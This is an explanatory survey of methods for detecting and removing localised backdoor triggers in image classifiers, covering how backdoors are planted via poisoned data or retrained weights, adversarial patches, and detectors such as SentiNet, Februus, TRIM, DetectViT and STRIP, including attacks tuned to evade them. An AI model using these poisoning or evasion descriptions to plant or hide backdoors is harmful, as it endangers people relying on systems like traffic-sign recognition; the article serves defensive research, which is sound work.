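# Detecting localised universal backdoor triggers in deep networks: SentiNet, Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and related methods

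## Localised universal triggers and the places a defender can look

A localised universal trigger is a small pattern that makes an image-recognition network give an output chosen by an attacker, whatever else the image shows. It might be a sticker on a road sign or a stamp in the corner of a photograph. Usually the network responds to the pattern because somebody tampered with its training data or with the finished network. Security researchers call this hidden response a backdoor or trojan, and a network that has one a backdoored model. A carefully made pattern can also control the output of a network that nobody has tampered with. Research on these attacks grew quickly from 2017, and detectors appeared within a year. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences.

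### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives out one number per class, which its users treat as probabilities. The class with the highest number is the label. In between lie layers of simple units. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer before by a set of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

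$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_0$ is the image and $a_i$ holds the values of layer $i$. Those values are the activations. The weights $w_i$ stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every image, while the activations change with each one. In the convolutional networks common in vision, each activation depends on only a small part of the previous layer, so the activations keep a rough map of where things sit in the picture.

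The standard example of a trigger comes from the same paper. Gu and colleagues trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They built a backdoor into some versions, and one of the triggers was a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, later tested their trigger detector on this network. They describe the network as reading a stop sign with the yellow flower as a warning sign, and found that it misread 134 of 145 such signs. In Gu and colleagues' own results, the flower made the network read 93.7% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The two papers give different target labels, but a car that relied on either reading might not stop.

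The flower is localised because it fills one small, contiguous part of the image. It is universal because the attacker makes it once and reuses it on different images. The speed-limit version of the attack covered only stop signs, so the flower works on stop signs in general but not necessarily on other signs. According to Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, most attacks and countermeasures concern triggers that work on inputs of any class. Attackers can also deliberately tie a trigger to certain classes, which causes problems for several detectors.

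A visible sticker can be a practical trigger because a bold pattern survives changes in viewpoint and lighting that would obscure a faint one, and many systems run without a person looking at each image.

### Three routes to the same effect

Gu and colleagues inserted their backdoor through the training data. They stamped the trigger on copies of some training images, gave those copies a target label, and trained the network on the mixture. The network learned its real task from the clean images and the link between trigger and target label from the stamped ones. They tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 pairings of true digit and target digit. In every pairing, the network assigned the target label to at least 99.91% of the stamped images.

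The share of the training data stamped with the trigger can be very small. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned example in ten thousand. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US traffic sign network to Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% when the trigger was present.

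An attacker can add a backdoor to a network after it has been trained. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) started with trained networks, without access to their training data. They picked a few internal units, computed a pattern that strongly activated them, and retrained the later layers so that activating those units produced the target label. This took minutes to hours. In their demonstration, a public face-recognition network classified photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott as the actor A.J. Buckley when the photographs carried a small semi-transparent stamp. Across their experiments, the attack added 2.35% test error on average, and 96.58% of stamped inputs from the original data received the target label. Because the attack leaves the original training data clean, a defender cannot detect it by inspecting that data.

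Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, left the network alone altogether. They searched for a patch $p$ that does well on average over many images, positions and sizes:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right].$$

Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the image $x$ with the patch pasted at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$, and $\hat y$ is the target label. The averaging makes the patch universal, because a pattern that relied on one background would score badly on the rest. In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that this happens because a training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so a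 network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective.

Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a backdoor, although nobody planted one. The attacker has less control over how it looks, which depends on the network, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger. When Chou and colleagues placed one over about a quarter of each image, it fooled the network on 338 of 400 images.

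In all of these cases, the attacker controls a small region of the scene and wants the network to output a particular label. An attacker who has planted a backdoor also wants the network to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Defenders differ in what they can inspect. A company that outsources training or downloads a network has only the finished network, while a company that trains its own network on outside data can inspect that data too. In both cases, researchers commonly assume that the defender has a clean validation set, a set of inputs known to be free of triggers. Some detectors also require access to the network's weights and activations (white-box access), while others require only the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs (black-box access).

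### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Someone who receives a network will normally measure its accuracy on held-out images. None of those images contains the trigger, so the backdoor does not activate and the accuracy looks normal. The network with the flower backdoor scored 90.2% on clean signs, against 90.0% for one trained without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' definition of the attack requires the network to meet the user's accuracy target, because the user would otherwise reject it.

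Testing more images of the same kind will not help find a backdoor, and neither will guessing at triggers. A square of 4 × 4 grey pixels, each with 256 possible levels, can take $2^{128}$ forms, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, without counting the different positions it could have in the image. A backdoor may well respond to patterns similar to its trigger, which shortens the search, but hardly enough to make guessing practical.

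### What a strong trigger leaves behind

Detectors work because a pattern that overrides any content has to outweigh everything else in the image every time, which is hard to do without leaving an unusually strong and consistent mark on the network's behaviour. Gu and colleagues saw such a mark in the last convolutional layer of their own sign network, where three groups of units became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other units.

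Detectors measure the mark in different ways. SentiNet, built by Chou and colleagues, cuts out the region that most influenced an image's label and checks whether it also changes the labels of other images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that poisoned and genuine training examples receive the same label for different reasons. For example, a poisoned "speed-limit sign" has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker, so its activations differ from those of a real speed-limit sign. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, follow an input from layer to layer and check whether it leaves the region that clean inputs occupy.

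Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, state the idea most exactly. They picture a backdoor as a shortcut into the target label from everywhere else. Let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the smallest change that turns inputs of every other class into label $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the trigger. If the network has a backdoor for $t$, they expect

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

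The first inequality holds almost by definition, because if the trigger works on every input, a change of the trigger's size is enough to send any input to the target label. The second is an empirical assumption that no comparably small pattern exists for the labels without a backdoor. Adversarial patches show that untampered networks do have overriding patterns of some size. The assumption looks reasonable when the trigger is as small as a Post-it note and the patch has to cover a quarter of the picture, but less so when the attacker spreads the trigger over the whole image or restricts it to certain source classes. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, similarly find the older tools effective against reusable patches but weak against triggers that change with each input.

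### Four places to look

A defender can look for the trigger in the training set, the trained model, each incoming input, or the activations an input produces in the model's layers.

| Place | Access needed | When it runs | Question it answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | The untrusted data and a network trained on it | After a first training run, before deployment | Which training examples are poisoned? | Activation clustering |
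| Finished model | The network, correctly labelled clean inputs and computing power | Before deployment | Does this network have a backdoor, and for which label? | Neural Cleanse |
| Incoming input | The network and, usually, some clean inputs | On each input during use | Does this input carry a trigger? | SentiNet |
| Path through the layers | Activations at many layers and a few clean inputs per class | On each input during use | Did this input reach its label the way clean inputs do? | TED++ |

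Other papers classify detection methods somewhat differently. Guo and colleagues use three levels (input data, model and training set), while Le and colleagues classify their own method as input-level detection and call it a "firewall" for a network already in use. The path through the layers still belongs in a separate row, because observing it requires white-box access, which some other input-level detectors don't need.

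The methods classify different things, and activation clustering classifies training examples. Unusually, it needs no trusted data, but the defender must have the training set and train a network on it first. Somebody who downloads a face-recognition network without its training data cannot use this method, and even the original data would not reveal the attack of Liu and colleagues.

Neural Cleanse inspects the model itself. It can detect a backdoor, identify the target label and produce a reconstruction of the trigger without seeing a single triggered image. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to adversarial patches, which need no backdoor, and to tampering after the inspection. Gao and colleagues describe attacks that flip bits of the weights in memory while the network is running, which no check before deployment can catch.

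SentiNet inspects inputs, and Chou and colleagues tested it against all three routes: poisoned data, altered weights and patches on an untampered network. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes such a detector as sitting between the user and the model, so it has to keep up with the system it protects. Guo and colleagues give the example of a driving system, where the check must finish in time for the car to act, whereas a model inspection can run overnight. If an input-level detector raises no alarm for a year, that is weak evidence that the network is clean, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

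### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two figures describe the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the attack success rate. If those images were included, a perfectly accurate network that ignored the trigger would still score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

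A detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Most detectors produce a suspicion score and raise an alarm above a threshold, so both rates depend on the threshold the defender chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

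Suppose a tester shows a sign classifier five stop signs with the flower and five without. The detector gives the flowered signs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.3, and the clean ones 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier gives four of the flowered signs the target label and correctly classifies the one that scored 0.3 as a stop sign.

- The attack success rate is 4/5, or 80%.
- With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three flowered signs and one clean one. The true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate 20%.
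- With the threshold at 0.28, it flags all five flowered signs and two clean ones, so the rates become 100% and 40%.
- There are 25 ways to pair a flowered sign with a clean one, and the flowered sign has the higher score in 22 of them. The AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88, at either threshold.

Papers count triggered inputs differently. Leaving out the sign on which the attack failed raises the true positive rate at the 0.5 threshold from 60% to 75%, with no change in the detector. Chou and colleagues exclude failed attacks, so their 85% for the flower backdoor is 114 detections out of the 134 signs that fooled the network, although 145 signs carried the flower. For Neural Cleanse, a true positive is a backdoored network that the method flags, so its rates are calculated over the networks the testers trained, which are often far fewer than the images in an input-level test.

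## SentiNet: cutting out the suspicious region and testing it on other images

Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet expecting that a trigger cut from one photograph and pasted onto others would make the network assign its target label to most of them, while a piece of an ordinary photograph rarely would. The method requires white-box access and about 100 clean images but no examples of an attack.

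### Finding the region

The network first classifies the whole image. The resulting label, called the suspect label, may be correct or may be the attacker's target. SentiNet then collects other labels that could apply to parts of the image. An algorithm called selective search divides the image into many regions using its patterns and edges, and the network classifies each region separately. SentiNet keeps the $k$ most confident labels that differ from the suspect label. Chou and colleagues advise setting $k$ slightly above the number of classes that usually appear in one image. They set $k = 2$ for ImageNet, a standard collection, because its photographs contain about 1.5 classes on average.

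The next step is a heatmap for the suspect label. SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image raised the score of a given class. It works on the last pooling layer of a convolutional network, where the activations form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability, and let $A^m_{ij}$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $m$. Grad-CAM calculates

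$$\alpha^c_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha^c_m A^m\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The weight $\alpha^c_m$ measures how strongly the class score responds, on average, to a small rise in the activations of map $m$. The heatmap $L^c$ adds up the maps with these weights. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains.

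Suppose one map has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.2, and their activations in some cell are 4 and 5. If no other map is active there, the cell's heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. SentiNet keeps the cells whose heat is at least 15% of the maximum. If the maximum is 8, the cut-off is 1.2, so SentiNet drops this cell. The remaining cells form a mask, which SentiNet enlarges to the size of the image.

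The mask often covers more than the trigger. On the face-recognition network that Liu and colleagues backdoored, Grad-CAM highlighted the person's face as well as the stamp in the corner. To correct this, SentiNet computes a mask for each of the extra labels and subtracts it from the suspect label's mask. A label that fits the real face produces a mask over the face, so the subtraction leaves mostly the stamp.

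### Pasting the region onto clean images

SentiNet copies the masked region onto each clean test image, runs the network on the results and counts how many receive the suspect label.

The count alone would cause false alarms, because a large region can change a label by covering the object underneath. For example, a close-up of a banana pasted over most of a photograph of a dog leaves little to classify except the banana. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region's content replaced by an inert pattern of the same shape, such as random noise, and records the network's average confidence in its labels. If confidence stays high, the shape left enough of each test image visible, so the region's content must have caused the label changes. If confidence drops sharply, the shape was hiding the objects, and a high count is weak evidence of an attack.

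The following invented numbers show how the two measures might come out for two photographs. The first shows a banana beside the printed "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues, and the network labels it "toaster". The mask covers the sticker. When the sticker is pasted onto 100 clean photographs, the network labels 93 of them "toaster". With noise in its place, the network's average confidence is 0.85, because the dogs and cars are still visible around it. The second photograph shows only a banana, close up, and the network labels it "banana". The mask covers 40% of the frame. When the masked region is pasted onto the same 100 photographs, the network labels 55 of them "banana", but noise of that shape lowers the average confidence to 0.40. A rule that flagged any count above 50 would flag both photographs, but one that also considered the average confidence could separate them.

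SentiNet learns such a rule from clean images alone. It plots each clean image as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the count on the vertical. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest points in each interval and fits a curve through them. Some clean points fall outside the curve, and their distances from it set a margin. SentiNet flags any new input that lies outside the curve by more than the margin. If the curve in the example passes through a count of 60 at confidence 0.40 and a count of 12 at confidence 0.85, the close-up is inside and the sticker is far outside.

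The defender fits the rule without attack data and therefore does not have to guess what a trigger looks like. However, the curve depends on the most extreme images in a fairly small clean sample, so a few unusual photographs can move it.

### Reported accuracy

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks that other researchers had published. The results below are from their full paper, and the true positive rates cover only the images on which the attack succeeded.

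| Network | Pattern | Inert pattern | Attack succeeded | True positives | Clean images | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face recognition | Trigger stamp | Random noise | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 400 | 0.3% |
| Face recognition | Trigger stamp | Checkerboard | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 400 | 0.5% |
| Road signs | Flower backdoor | Random noise | 134 of 145 | 114 (85.0%) | 145 | 19 (13.1%) |
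| ImageNet | One adversarial patch | Random noise | 338 of 400 | 333 (98.5%) | 400 | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Two adversarial patches | Random noise | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 400 | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Printed patch on video | Random noise | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 610 frames | 9.8% |

The paper's headline figures are a true positive rate of 96.22% and a true negative rate of 95.36%, the latter being the share of clean images that pass. Chou and colleagues repeat both in the shorter workshop version of 2020. They are plain averages of the first five rows:

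$$\frac{99.2 + 99.2 + 85.0 + 98.5 + 99.2}{5} = 96.22.$$

Two of those rows use the same face network and trigger and differ only in the inert pattern. Another two use the same ImageNet network with one or two copies of a patch. The road-sign network, where SentiNet did worst, therefore has only a fifth of the weight in the average, although it is one of three networks. Counting each network once, with random noise as the inert pattern and one copy of the patch, gives 94.2% and 94.0%. The average does not include the video.

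The road-sign results deserve more weight than the headline result gives them, because road signs are the standard example of why such a detector is useful. SentiNet missed 20 of the 134 successful attacks and flagged about one clean sign in eight. Where attacks are rare, those false alarms would far outnumber the real detections. Chou and colleagues attribute the errors to the heatmaps. The road-sign network's pooling layer has a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 for the face network, and a coarser grid produces masks that include unrelated parts of the sign.

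The test set may also have contributed. Chou and colleagues drew their 100 test images equally from every class, and Gu and colleagues' network sorts signs into only three classes, so about a third of the images would already have belonged to the suspect class. The published algorithm counts every image that the network gives that label after the pasting, including these. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this hardly matters. A defender whose network has few classes should leave images of the suspect class out of the count.

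For the video, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it, in various positions and orientations. The unprotected network labelled every clean frame correctly and every patched frame incorrectly. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 patched frames and passed 90.2% of the 610 clean ones. They report that a majority vote over ten frames at a time would give the correct result throughout both videos. This is good evidence that the method works on camera footage and from changing angles, but the test used only one object and one patch, so it is weak evidence about other scenes.

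The paper's text and table disagree in a few places:

- With two patches, the text reports 368 detections out of 369, which is 99.7%, while the table gives 99.2%.
- The text describes the 19 false alarms on clean road signs as 14.8% false negatives. Nineteen of 145 is 13.1%, the table's false positive rate, and 14.8% is the table's figure for missed attacks.
- The discussion gives the road-sign true positive rate as 85.5%, and the table gives 85.0%.
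- For the video, the text names a checkerboard as the inert pattern and the table names random noise.

None of these changes the overall result, though anyone comparing a new detector with SentiNet should take the counts where the paper provides them.

### Attackers who know about SentiNet

Chou and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of the method. An attacker who could change the whole image could move the heatmap anywhere, but a localised attack can change only one region, and such changes affected the heatmap only near that region. When the attacker tried to keep a patch out of the heatmap, the patch became worse at fooling the network. Chou and colleagues generated 40 patches for each setting and tried each on 100 images. At the best compromise they found, about 10% of attempts both fooled the network and escaped the heatmap.

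That supports the method's premise that a region cannot control the label without mattering to it. Still, 10% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The experiment also used patches on an untampered network, and an attacker who trains the network has more freedom. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) examined that case in *Februus*, a later defence that also relies on Grad-CAM. On a Belgian traffic-sign network, they found that the harder the attacker worked to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM, the more both clean accuracy and attack success fell. The network's average confidence dropped below 20%, which would itself alert a careful user.

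For the remaining parts of SentiNet, Chou and colleagues mostly argue that an attack would be difficult rather than testing one. For instance, a network's supplier could prepare it to respond to a particular inert pattern. They reply that the defender can choose the pattern after receiving the network and check that it has no effect. On the face network, noise and a checkerboard gave almost the same results.

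Qiu, Sun and colleagues later found in *BELT* (2023) that SentiNet separated ordinary patch triggers from clean images but failed to do so after they modified the backdoor.

### Where the method breaks down

The heatmap has to cover the trigger and little else. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM does not always capture a whole trigger, so it uses the hot region only as a starting point and searches inside it for the exact pattern. *Explainability Matters* (2021), a study of medical images, found that Grad-CAM located the trigger more precisely when applied to a middle layer of the network than to the last one, so using a middle layer may improve the heatmap.

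*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports a more serious failure, with a backdoor whose poisoned training images do not show the trigger. On three convolutional networks, the region Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly missed the trigger even on images where the attack succeeded. Covering that region barely helped. On ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 34.8% before and 37.2% after. These attacks were much weaker than the ones Chou and colleagues tested, with success rates between 35% and 55%, and each worked only on images from one source class. Grad-CAM seems much less reliable for triggers that only sometimes change the network's decision than for triggers that dominate it.

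Large pasted regions cause a different problem because they hide more of each test image. This lowers the confidence measured with the inert pattern and moves the point towards the area where clean images lie. Chou and colleagues found that large, semi-transparent patches could fall below the boundary while still fooling the network about 90% of the time. They point out that it's less clear what counts as an attack at this size, since a large enough picture of a real toaster also makes the network classify the image as a toaster.

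SentiNet also assumes that the trigger is one compact region that works on any image. It handled two copies of the same patch well, with masks that picked out both copies 97.4% of the time, but each copy could fool the network by itself. A trigger made of separate pieces that work only in combination is harder, and Chou and colleagues list it as an open problem, along with patterns made for one specific image, which have no effect when pasted onto others. A source-specific trigger should fall between a universal trigger and an image-specific pattern, because it can change the network's prediction only for test images from its source classes.

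SentiNet is also slow. Chou and colleagues report a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image, of which selective search takes about 2 seconds and Grad-CAM 0.4. Running the network on the test images took another 2.5 seconds in their implementation, but they attributed most of this to the software and counted only 0.1 seconds. The times they measured add up to nearly 5 seconds. Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for face recognition. Guo and colleagues put the total at three times the network's normal running time, which is hard to reconcile with either figure when a plain pass through the network takes 0.1 seconds or less. Neural networks can divide up an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues rejected them because an attacker can manipulate their output. A delay of several seconds may be acceptable for a face scanner at a door, but Doan and colleagues estimate that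 a car can allow only about 0.1 seconds.

### Removing the region instead of testing it

A car that detects an attack still needs to know what the sign is. Chou and colleagues suggested that SentiNet could cover the suspicious region with the inert pattern and classify what remained. Doan and colleagues developed a similar idea into a complete defence, Februus, which finds the most influential region with Grad-CAM, replaces it with a plain box, and fills the box with a plausible background before the network classifies the image. Februus does this to every input without deciding whether an attack has taken place, so it needs neither selective search nor pasting. It added 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

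Filling the removed region matters because leaving it empty lowered accuracy by as much as ten percentage points. Doan and colleagues fill it with a generative adversarial network, in which one network repaints missing areas while others learn to tell repainted images from real ones, and this competition improves the repainting. Training needs only unlabelled clean images. The defender chooses the largest region that Februus can cut and repaint while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out images.

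Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to at most 0.25% on four tasks covering everyday objects, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.07 percentage points for faces and 1.65 for German signs, though Doan and colleagues describe it as unaffected. The error rate on German signs rose from 3.2% to 4.9%.

Removal doesn't depend on the trigger working on other images, so it has an advantage over SentiNet against source-specific triggers. Doan and colleagues built a face-recognition backdoor that worked mainly for 50 of the 170 people in the data, and Februus reduced its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. With large triggers, restoring the image is harder than stopping the attack. When the trigger covered a quarter of a German road sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after removal, but the network identified just 80.61% of the repainted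 signs correctly because so much of the original was missing.

In later versions, the defender needs less access. *Mask and Restore* (2023) locates possible triggers with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and uses only the labels that the protected network returns. The most recent defence of this kind is TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026). It also requires only labels and no clean images. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the input into regions. TRIM ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image, because it is probably the main object, and repaints each of the others in turn. If repainting a region changes the label, TRIM marks that region as suspicious. It then repaints all the marked regions together and classifies the result.

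TRIM thus tests whether an image's label changes without the region, while SentiNet tests whether the region changes the labels of other images. Small parts of clean images can also determine the label, and TRIM has no second test to tell them apart from triggers, which may explain part of its loss of accuracy. Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, TRIM cut the attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ten classes from ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. TRIM did worst against triggers that change with each input, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time. Two triggers in one image can also defeat it if either is strong enough to keep the label unchanged while TRIM repaints the other.

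It is also slow at its best quality, taking about seven seconds per ImageNet picture to repaint with a generative image model at the recommended settings. A simple algorithm that fills each gap from neighbouring pixels takes 0.02 seconds per repair, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used it for the small images. TRIM saves further time by keeping a record of regions it has already checked. After 1,000 ImageNet pictures, only 28% of regions still needed repainting.

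Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to robots, where a trigger in the camera image can change how the robot moves. The defence in *When Attention Betrays* (2026) finds parts of the image that receive abnormal attention inside the robot's control model and reconstructs the scene without the trigger. *TrustVLA* (2026) compares its defence with an idealised one that already knows where the trigger is. The gap between the two shows how much room there is to improve the search for the trigger. If the idealised version also fails, the repainting may also be at fault, because it can remove something the robot needs for its task.

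### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and, in each layer, use several components called attention heads to calculate how much each tile should influence the others. Triggers are easier to locate in these models. Subramanya and colleagues used a heatmap based on attention and gradients, which clearly marked the same kind of hidden trigger that Grad-CAM had missed in convolutional networks. They covered the hottest spot on the heatmap with a black square. On ViT-Base, a standard transformer, this cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On another transformer, CaiT, the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 31.0%, but accuracy dropped by 11 percentage points.

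The black square was the same size as the trigger, but a real defender would not know the trigger's size. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) retested the defence with a 30 × 30 pixel square and reported worse results. Patch triggers still succeeded between 7.6% and 54% of the time, depending on the trigger and dataset, and the defence generally failed against triggers that were not patches.

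More recent work measures the model's attention directly and flags triggered images without repainting anything. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) hides more and more of an input and tracks its embedding, the list of numbers with which the model summarises the image. The embedding of a triggered image hardly changes while the trigger still works, then shifts sharply once enough of the trigger is hidden and attention returns to the rest of the image.

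Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, avoid the repeated masking. In a clean image, different attention heads concentrate on different places. A strong local trigger draws nearly all of them to the same tiles. For each layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the share of attention that head $h$ gives to each tile when the model forms its summary of the image. DetectViT calculates

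$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h<h'} \cos\big(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 when they attend to entirely different tiles. The first score is the average cosine over all pairs of heads, taken from the layer where that average is highest. A second score measures how much the heads differ in how narrowly they focus, which helps detect faint triggers spread over the whole image. The defender computes both scores on 64 or 128 clean images, which need not resemble the model's normal inputs, and sets each threshold three standard deviations above the mean. DetectViT flags an input that exceeds either threshold.

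Huang and colleagues tested it on four attacks, three of which use patches. The table gives true positive rates followed by false positive rates.

| Attack | Trigger | First score alone | Both scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadViT | Patch | 100% / 0.54% | 100% / 1.58% |
| TrojViT | Patches | 90.4% / 4.22% | 90.8% / 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% / 0.02% | 100% / 0.17% |
| BadVision | Faint, whole image | 0% / 0% | 96% / 3.00% |

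For localised triggers, the first score accounts for nearly all the detections and the second mostly adds false alarms, so a defender worried only about stickers could leave the second out. In the same tests, BackdoorIDS caught 93% of the BadCLIP inputs but only 5% of the TrojViT ones, because TrojViT alters the final classification stage and leaves the embeddings looking normal.

DetectViT took between 12 and 23 milliseconds per image, most of it for the model's ordinary computation. Its false positive rates depend heavily on the clean images used to set the thresholds. The 0.17% rate for BadCLIP was obtained with thresholds set on 128 photographs of plants and animals, and was the lowest among the 14 combinations of image source and sample size that Huang and colleagues tried. With 128 photographs of food, the rate was 8.52%. A threshold of three standard deviations should give a false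 positive rate of about 0.15% per score if the clean images resemble the inputs in use, so a defender who has such images should use them.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to suppress both scores while training the backdoor. For BadCLIP and BadVision, detection fell to almost zero, but the attacks succeeded only 15% and 11% of the time. The BadViT trigger still worked, but DetectViT caught every triggered input, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 41%. DetectViT relies on the attention of a separate summary element, so it cannot be applied directly to transformers that lack one. It also cannot detect a backdoor triggered by a naturally unusual feature of a scene, because there is no added pattern for the attention heads to converge on.

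## Perturbing an input and watching whether the prediction holds

SentiNet and DetectViT look for the place in an image where a trigger acts. Other input-level detectors ignore location and instead disturb the whole input, or the network itself, and record whether the predicted label changes. The label of an ordinary stop sign photograph depends on the sign, and a strong enough disturbance will change it. A label caused by a trigger should change at a different rate, because the network learned to link the trigger to the target label separately from its real task.

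A triggered input's prediction can be more or less stable than a clean input's, depending on the perturbation. When a triggered photograph is blended with other photographs, it tends to keep its predicted label longer than a clean one does, because the trigger outweighs whatever is mixed in. Noise or blur, however, may spoil the trigger's exact pixel pattern early on, and the model then predicts the true label again. Such a detector must therefore assume which perturbations a trigger survives, and most of the failures below happen when that assumption is wrong.

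All of these methods run the network several times per input, and the number of these forward passes largely determines how much computation they need.

### STRIP: blending the input with clean images

The oldest of the four main methods comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*. It draws $N$ images at random from a clean set, blends each one with the incoming image, and has the network classify the $N$ blends. Blending here means a weighted sum of the two images, pixel by pixel. STRIP then calculates the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain the network is. If the network has $M$ classes and gives blend $n$ the probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$, then

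$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

$H_n$ is 0 when the network assigns all probability to one class and $\log_2 M$ when it assigns equal probability to all $M$ classes. STRIP flags the input if the average $H$ is at or below a boundary, which the defender sets from the entropies of clean inputs.

The invented figures below show the calculation for a sign network with three classes. The probabilities are for speed limit, stop and warning, in that order. The flower trigger's target label is speed limit.

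| Blend | Stop sign with flower | Entropy | Clean stop sign | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Average | | 0.18 | | 1.39 |

With a boundary of 0.5, STRIP would flag the first sign and pass the second, whose entropy is close to the maximum of 1.58.

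The formula for $H$ averages the uncertainty within each blend and never compares one blend with another, so it doesn't quite measure what the paper's explanation suggests. Gao and colleagues argue that the labels of a clean input vary from blend to blend while those of a triggered input stay the same. Suppose the three blends of a clean sign were labelled speed limit, stop and warning, each with a probability of 0.98. All three labels differ, yet the average entropy would be 0.16, and STRIP would flag the sign. The method works when blending makes the network unsure, which usually happens with photographs but less often with very simple images.

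The defender needs some clean images, which can be unlabelled, and the network's output probabilities, but not its weights. Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per input in their main tests. For traffic signs, they found that ten were enough. Ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds in total, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. They suggest raising the number of blends, $N$, until the spread of entropies among clean inputs stops changing, which a defender can check without triggered images.

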